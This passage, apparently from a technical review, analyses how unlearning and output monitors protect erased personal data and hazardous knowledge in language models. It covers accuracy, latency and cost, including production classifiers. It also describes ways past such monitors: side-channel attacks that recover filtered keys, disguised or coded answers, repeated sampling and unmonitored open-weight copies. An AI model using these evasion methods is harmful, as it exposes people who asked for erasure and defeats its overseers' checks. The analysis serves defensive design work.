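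A company that relies on a filter alone is legally safe only if Hamburg is right or if the company can show that changing the model would be disproportionate. Unlearning the data and then monitoring the output should be easier to defend. But the German conference also wants it to be permanently impossible to link erased data to a person again, and an unlearned model may fail that test if its hidden states still contain that data.

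### Hazardous knowledge

None of this applies when the removed content is instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody has asked for their personal data to be erased. The developer may keep the original documents, examples of forbidden answers and a trained classifier for as long as they are useful, and can improve the monitor by recomputing embeddings from the stored text.

The record still needs protection, because a collection of dangerous answers would be valuable to a thief. Broad rules or classifier weights are safer to store than complete instructions if they detect the material equally well. There is less need to hide that the topic is forbidden, so the system can openly refuse to explain how to make a weapon. But the developer has to avoid a filter that blocks only correct instructions, because a user could work out which of several attempts was right by seeing which one was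 blocked.

### What a block reveals

For personal data, the mere existence of an entry can be sensitive. Users speculated about why each person was on ChatGPT's list. A block also suggests to strangers, who may not have known, that the company once held something about the person.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the system refuses to answer questions about other people. Suppose one private individual in 1,000 is on the list, and the monitor blocks 95% of questions about those people. If the system also refuses 5% of questions about everyone else, the chance that a refusal concerns someone on the list is

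(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05),

or about 2%. If it refuses only 0.1% of questions about everyone else, the chance rises to 49%. A more accurate filter therefore reveals more about its list. A general rule that applies equally to all private individuals reveals nothing about who requested deletion.

Blocks can also reveal the stored text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Anything the system writes must be absent from the filter's list, so its outputs rule out wrong guesses. In a simulated system, the Bloom filter held 1,000 private cryptographic keys that were not in the model's training data. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with almost the same success for models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

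The model had never seen these keys, so the leak must have come from the filter. Neither unlearning nor differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model, would have prevented it. The filter responds to every entry in full, however the company trained the model.

The attack had advantages that may not exist elsewhere, because the researchers knew how each key began and the filter matched exact text. It needed an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries, depending on the model, which a provider could notice and stop. But the keys were long and random. A birth date or an occupation has far fewer possible values, so a limit on queries would protect it much less. A filter that matches meaning instead of exact wording would give less precise information about the text, but it could still confirm such a fact.

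The method also worked, with some errors, on GitHub Copilot, a commercial product whose design was secret. Debenedetti and colleagues used what it blocked to infer that its training data collection had ended in October 2021.

Monitors that store requests from many accounts can disclose what other users did. In another of the researchers' experiments, a filter for an image classifier rejected any image that closely resembled an earlier submission. They used its rejections to identify, without error, which of 2,000 images simulated users had submitted. Brown and colleagues' monitor against split-up attacks also pools requests across accounts, but it should reveal less because similarity alone does not make it refuse. A monitor that blocked the last missing piece of an unlearned fact could leak more serious information if it counted other people's conversations, because a refusal would suggest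 that someone had already received the other pieces.

### Recognising answers about forgotten people

Even without explicitly blocking an answer, a system can reveal whom it was made to forget if its answers about those people look unusual. Tiwary and colleagues measured this by comparing each unlearned model's answers to forget-set questions with its answers to similar questions about invented authors who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Their simulated attacker saw only the text.

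The attacker looked for four signs:

- similarity to a bank of 100 refusals such as "I don't know"
- a classifier's judgement that the answer is compatible with the speaker not knowing
- a first-person opening or several negative words
- repeated phrases

The researchers ranked the answers on each sign and took the highest of an answer's four ranks as its abnormality score. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set answer scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the comparison group. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They converted this into a leakage score,

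min[2(1 − AUROC), 1],

in which 1 means the attacker has learned nothing and 0 means the attacker can separate the groups perfectly.

On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 forgotten authors, eleven unlearning methods scored 0.753 on average. The lowest score was 0.426, for PDU, which limits how much unlearning can reduce performance on the retain set. PDU had a perfect score of 1 on both smaller models, so a method that seems to disclose little in a small model may disclose more in a larger one.

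The combined score can hide a strong clue. The table compares it with the AUROC the researchers report for a single sign.

| Method | Leakage score | AUROC it implies | AUROC from one sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (trained to refuse) | 0.710 | 0.65 | 0.88, from refusal wording |
| Gradient difference | 0.910 | 0.55 | Above 0.97, from repetition |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.482 | 0.76 | 0.79 to 0.98 across three model sizes, from repetition |

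An attacker who looked only for repeated phrases would nearly always detect gradient difference, even though it looks almost undetectable by the combined score. That score takes the highest of four ranks, which probably hides the useful signal in noise from the other three. For DPO, refusal wording was easier to detect in larger models, with an AUROC of 0.61 at one billion parameters and 0.73 at three billion.

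Tiwary and colleagues also wanted the provider to be able to show that it had acted on a request. For an answer of T tokens, they calculate the average gap between the original and unlearned models,

G = (1/T) Σ [log p_original(token) − log p_unlearned(token)].

A large gap for the requested data and a small one for everything else is evidence that unlearning changed the right answers, but it does not prove that the information has gone. Some methods left no clear gap, so the researchers trained those models further to widen it. This made the answers easier for an outsider to recognise. For gradient ascent, the attacker's advantage (the distance of the AUROC from 0.5) rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

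As a remedy, their system lets the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts with too large a gap. After a rejection, it bans the draft's content words and tries again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it returns the draft with the smallest gap, so the user may still see a rejected draft. The average leakage score rose from 0.753 to 0.993, which the researchers describe as parity with a retain model.

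The leakage score overstates how well the remedy works because it counts any AUROC below 0.5 as perfect, even though an attacker can reverse the rule and treat unusually normal answers as suspicious. In a separate comparison that allowed for this, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 before the remedy and from 0.11 to 0.15 afterwards. The worst methods improved considerably, but gradient ascent, which started at 0.10, did not improve.

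Since the original model still writes every answer, the two models together serve as the reference record. The researchers warn that someone with access to the weights could use the difference between them to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted. This setup is poorly suited to an erasure request if the law requires the data to be removed from the model.

Even answers that have nothing to do with the forget set can reveal that unlearning took place. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers that distinguished unlearned models from ordinary ones with over 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts. Larger models were easier to identify. Knowing that a model has forgotten someone is much less harmful than knowing whom, but it could encourage a person to try to find out.

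### Plausible answers and honest refusals

An invented answer hides an entry better than a refusal if the model normally invents details about people it does not know. But invented answers can also reveal the truth by avoiding it too consistently, as CURE's did when it gave forgotten answers less often than a retain model that was guessing. A system that always gives the false answer to a yes-or-no question discloses as much as one that always gives the true answer. To imitate ignorance properly, the system would sometimes have to state the forgotten fact by chance, which the person who requested deletion is unlikely to accept.

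The larger objection is the harm to real people. CNIL gives the examples of a model that falsely attributes a crime to someone or presents a living person as dead. Even GUARD's milder "unemployed" would be a false statement about a man who may never have been in the forget set. The German authorities point out that people have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A company's response to an erasure request could therefore give someone grounds for a correction request. According to the ICO, a company can refuse an erasure request because of its overriding interests, but it cannot refuse a correction request on that ground.

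For personal facts, it is usually better for the system to give a refusal that it also gives for people who are not on the list. If it declines to discuss the family of any private individual, a question about Hsiao's father gets the same honest reply as a question about a stranger's father. The wording and delay must also match, because a slower or differently phrased refusal would reveal who is on the list. Users lose some harmless answers, but the system avoids both making false statements and exposing the list. This works less well for public figures, because users expect answers about them and will notice when they are missing. An honest refusal may then reveal that the person is on the list, and the company should tell the person about this risk when they request removal.

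## Accuracy, delay and coverage

A company that runs a monitor on every answer will block some harmless answers, make users wait longer, and still miss some disclosures. The size of these problems is hard to judge from published tests, because many of the test questions are about the removed material, which most users will never ask about.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them disclose forgotten content. A monitor that catches 95% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless answers, it raises about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all its alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

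πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of answers that disclose something, r is the share of disclosures the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. When disclosures are this rare, f matters far more than r. Catching all 100 disclosures instead of 95 would still leave only about 1% of the alarms correct.

Blocking every answer a monitor flags may be acceptable if a missed disclosure does much more harm than a lost answer. Let M be the harm from a missed disclosure and B the harm from blocking a harmless answer. If an answer has probability p of disclosing something, blocking it does less harm on average when p > B/(B + M). The first monitor raises 105 false alarms for each correct one, so blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if M is at least 105 times B. That ratio is easy to defend if the removed content is instructions for making a pathogen, but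 much harder to defend if it is the profession of someone's father.

Most monitors produce a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which to act. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless answers but misses more disclosures. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their monitor marks individual tokens as harmful and stops the model after marking k of them. As they raised k, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

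The 98% depends heavily on the test data, in which about 44% of responses were harmful. The published figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless responses at the lowest k and 1.5% at the highest. If it had the same error rates on the million answers above, the highest k would give 91 correct alarms and about 15,000 false ones, so only 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

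The monitor that Brown and colleagues built to catch attacks split across accounts has the same trade-off. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, raising the share of attacks caught from 65.8% to 85.0% almost tripled the share of harmless conversations interrupted, to 4.30%.

Flagging an answer only when two different monitors agree can help more than moving a threshold. If each monitor catches 95% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, both will flag about 90% of disclosures and 0.01% of harmless answers. Compared with using one monitor, this misses about five more disclosures in 100 but avoids 99% of the false alarms. Real monitors' errors tend to overlap somewhat, so the actual gain would be smaller.

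### How much time a check adds

For a monitor that waits for a finished draft, the average time per answer is

T = G + C + wR,

where G is the time to generate the draft, C is the time to check it, w is the share of drafts that the system rewrites and R is the time a rewrite takes. False alarms count towards w too.

CURE, which compares each draft with a list of forgotten facts, took 1.32 times as long as the original model on TOFU. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* attributes most of the delay to rewriting. If a check takes 5% as long as an answer and a rewrite takes as long as an answer, CURE would have rewritten 27% of the drafts. The ratio would fall to 1.06 if it rewrote only 1% of drafts, and rise to 2.05 if every question touched the forget set and every draft was rewritten. The delay therefore depends as much on the mix of questions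 as on CURE.

ECO, which scrambles the prompt when it detects a forgotten subject, took 1.38 times as long. The researchers attribute this to its additional components, which include a classifier and a program that finds names. ECO adds 233 million parameters, while CURE adds 14 million. At two bytes per parameter, these take up about 466 and 28 megabytes, both small compared with the 16 gigabytes that an eight-billion-parameter model needs.

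The time *ICCU* saves also depends on the mix of questions. Its quick distance check saves a lot of time on harmless questions, but it saved only about one millisecond on hazardous ones because nearly all of them went on to the slower check.

Using a smaller model as the judge may save little time and can greatly reduce accuracy. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber checks requests to its customer-facing AI agents and the agents' replies. Uber wanted each check to take under 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this consistently because sending the text over the network took too long. Among the models Uber could run itself, one with three billion parameters took a median of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100%.

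The chosen model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token, which explains its speed. It still needs about 30 gigabytes of memory to hold all 30 billion at one byte each. It approved 15% of the attacks in the test, compared with 11% for the smallest model, so part of its advantage comes from being more permissive.

### Checking text as it appears

Chatbots usually show their answers word by word. If a monitor waits for the finished draft, the user sees nothing until the whole answer is ready. If the company shows the text immediately and checks it afterwards, the user may already have read the fact that unlearning was meant to remove. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out this problem for private information in general.

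A compromise is to hold back a sentence or so at a time. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collect the model's output in short chunks and show each one only after a four-billion-parameter monitor has read the text up to that point. The model writes the next chunk while the monitor reads. They estimated the delay by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, at 36 milliseconds per check. The last column of the table applies their figures to a model that writes 80 tokens a second.

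| When the monitor checks | Time added to the whole answer | Wait for the first visible words |
|---|---|---|
| After the full answer | 36 ms | 2.04 s |
| After each chunk, while the model waits | 576 ms | 0.16 s |
| After each chunk, while the model continues | 36 ms | 0.16 s |

The last method works because the model takes 125 milliseconds to write the next chunk, which is longer than the check takes. At 320 tokens a second, a check takes slightly longer than a chunk, and the added time rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures are simulated, and timings on a busy server would probably vary more.

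Monitors can also keep up with a model as it generates each token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares how long monitors take to make a decision with how long a model takes to produce a token. All the monitors tested kept pace on average, even with a fast eight-billion-parameter model. *Kelp* (2025) describes a 20-million-parameter monitor that reads the model's hidden states and adds less than half a millisecond per token.

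Accuracy is harder to maintain than speed. Each partial text gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, and half a sentence can look more harmful than the whole. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on complete responses wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones when it read them whole, but 36.8% when it judged the partial text as each response grew. A version trained to judge incomplete text wrongly flagged 2.3%. SentGuard, also trained on partial responses, wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses across five benchmarks. At that rate, the million answers above would produce about 74,000 false alarms.

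Streaming monitors can often stop a harmful response early. Li and colleagues' monitor needed only the first 18% of a response on average, and SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. Such monitors are unlikely to detect recovered facts as early. A response that explains how to commit a crime is usually recognizable from the start, but a reading list on leadership may mention Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father only in its last line. Holding back each sentence until it has been checked would still stop that line. It would not stop a fact spread over several sentences, because the user would already have read the earlier ones.

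### What output classifiers cost in production

The most detailed production figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

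In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks. They compared four designs, including their own implementation of the earlier one, and paid people to attack them. They counted an attack as a serious success if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (%) | Serious successes per million attempts | Production requests refused (%) |
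|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

If the earlier design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the last one would add less than 1%. The last design also appears more secure than the one above it, but this is less certain because the comparison rests on one serious success in 198,000 attempts against five in 569,000.

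Most of the saving comes from the probe, which reuses hidden states the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters. The probe sent 5.5% of production traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined their scores to decide whether to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result at Google DeepMind, where a probe backed by a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

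A monitor for forgotten facts could copy this arrangement, but not the probe itself. Cunningham and colleagues averaged their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. "Civil engineer" takes up only a few tokens, so the averaging could hide it. It may be better to train a probe to detect any statement about a private individual's life, and have a second check compare those statements with the forgotten facts.

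Even at Anthropic's low refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals would be false alarms if disclosures were rare. A monitor with that rate would refuse 500 of a million answers. If only 100 of the million disclosed removed content, at most one refusal in five would be correct.

Keeping a record of earlier requests adds surprisingly little delay if the monitor summarises them. Brown and colleagues group similar requests and compare each new one only with the average of each group. If there are M groups and each embedding has d numbers, the cost of a request grows roughly as

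dM + M log M + qJ,

where the second term is for sorting the groups by similarity. J is the cost of having a language model read the related requests, and q is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 groups and 1,000 numbers per embedding, the comparison takes ten million multiplications, whereas comparing the request with a million earlier ones would take a billion. About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the language model. The memory required grew in proportion to the number of groups. These costs come on top of the ordinary monitor, which still has to score every request.

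### Combining unlearning with a monitor

Unlearning reduces the number of disclosures that reach the monitor, and the monitor catches some of the rest. The combined leakage rate is the unlearned model's leakage rate multiplied by the share of those leaks that the monitor misses. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* gives separate results for CURE and for the unlearning method RMU. The table shows estimates of their combined leakage rate, assuming that CURE misses the same share of leaks from the RMU-unlearned model as from the original model.

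| Questions | RMU's leakage rate (%) | Share of leaks CURE misses (%) | Combined leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.00 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| Indirect | 14.55 | 30.8 | 4.5 |

For equal numbers of direct and indirect questions, the combined rate averages 2.3%. Multiplying the average leakage rate (9.3%) by the average miss rate (6.2%) gives only 0.6%, about a quarter of the combined rate, because both methods do worst on the same questions. RMU mainly reacts when a question names the forgotten person, and CURE needs distinctive words to find the right record.

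The 4.5% for indirect questions may be too low for the same reason, since some of these questions contain fewer clues than others. If RMU leaked on every question where CURE fails, the combined rate would be 4.8%, the same as for CURE alone. The difference is small because RMU prevents so few indirect leaks. Much of either figure may come from lucky guesses, since a retain model's rate is almost as high.

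A larger increase is possible if CURE fails to recognise the unlearned model's odd or partial wording. In the worst case, it would catch nothing and the rate would stay at 14.55%. The two methods may also interfere with each other. CURE's corrector is the original model with some extra weights, and it must read records that name the forgotten people. If the developer built it on a model that RMU had altered, those names could make the corrector produce nonsense. Keeping an unaltered copy for the corrector would avoid this, but the developer would need memory for a second full model, and the copy's weights would still contain the forgotten data.

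A second layer helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the first. When Cunningham and colleagues combined classifiers, they found that two language models tended to misjudge the same attacks, so using both helped only modestly. The probe's errors were less correlated with theirs, and combining it with one of the language models worked much better. For the same reason, a monitor that reads the answer should complement unlearning better than one that recognises the same names in the question.

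### Repeated attempts, coded answers and other languages

Most of these leakage rates come from one answer to each question, but a user can ask again. If an answer has probability p of getting a disclosure past the monitor, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 4.5% chance of leaking removed content, the chance of at least one leak is 37% after ten attempts and 90% after 50. But a 4.5% leakage rate could also mean that 4.5% of questions leak every time and the rest never do, so repeating a question would make no difference. A company can find out which is the case by sampling many answers to each question before it releases the model.

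What the user learns also depends on how the system hides the fact. A single answer among 49 refusals stands out, but if the system invents a different profession the other 49 times, the user can't easily tell which one is true. Limiting repeated questions about the same person would help in both cases.

Anthropic's results show that a monitor can withstand many attempts by testers who needed long, detailed answers to several questions. These results may not apply to shorter disclosures, such as the occupation of Hsiao's father, which takes only two words to state.

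Users can also ask the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings or put extra characters between letters. A classifier that reads only the answer may miss content disguised this way, so Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier the question too. Disguising the output can make the model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This makes complicated instructions somewhat harder to extract, but a model should have little trouble spelling out a profession in code.

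A filter can block too much in other languages as well as too little. *ICCU* reports that its filter recognised questions about forgotten authors as well in Russian as in English, but it refused 4.9% of questions about other authors in Russian, compared with 0.6% in English. A provider that set its threshold using only English tests would therefore block many more harmless questions from Russian speakers than it expected.

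A company can estimate coverage by weighting each kind of disclosure by how often it occurs. Suppose 80% of disclosures are answers to direct questions, 15% are answers to indirect questions and 5% go to an outside search engine that the monitor does not check. If the monitor catches 98% of the first group, 69% of the second and none of the third, its coverage is 89%. A test that used only direct questions would have estimated coverage at 98%.

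### When users run the model themselves

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the monitor, and then only the unlearning offers any protection. If the developer had relied on CURE alone, the leakage rate for direct questions would return to the original model's 98.25%.

Even if most users kept the monitor, so that 80% of direct questions went to copies with CURE and 20% to copies without it, the overall leakage rate would be 21.5%, almost ten times CURE's own rate. That average could also be misleading, because a person determined to find the fact would need only one unmonitored copy.

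Some monitors, such as CURE, compare answers with a stored list of forgotten facts. Users need the list to run the monitor, so a developer that published the monitor with its model would also have to publish the information that people had asked it to remove.
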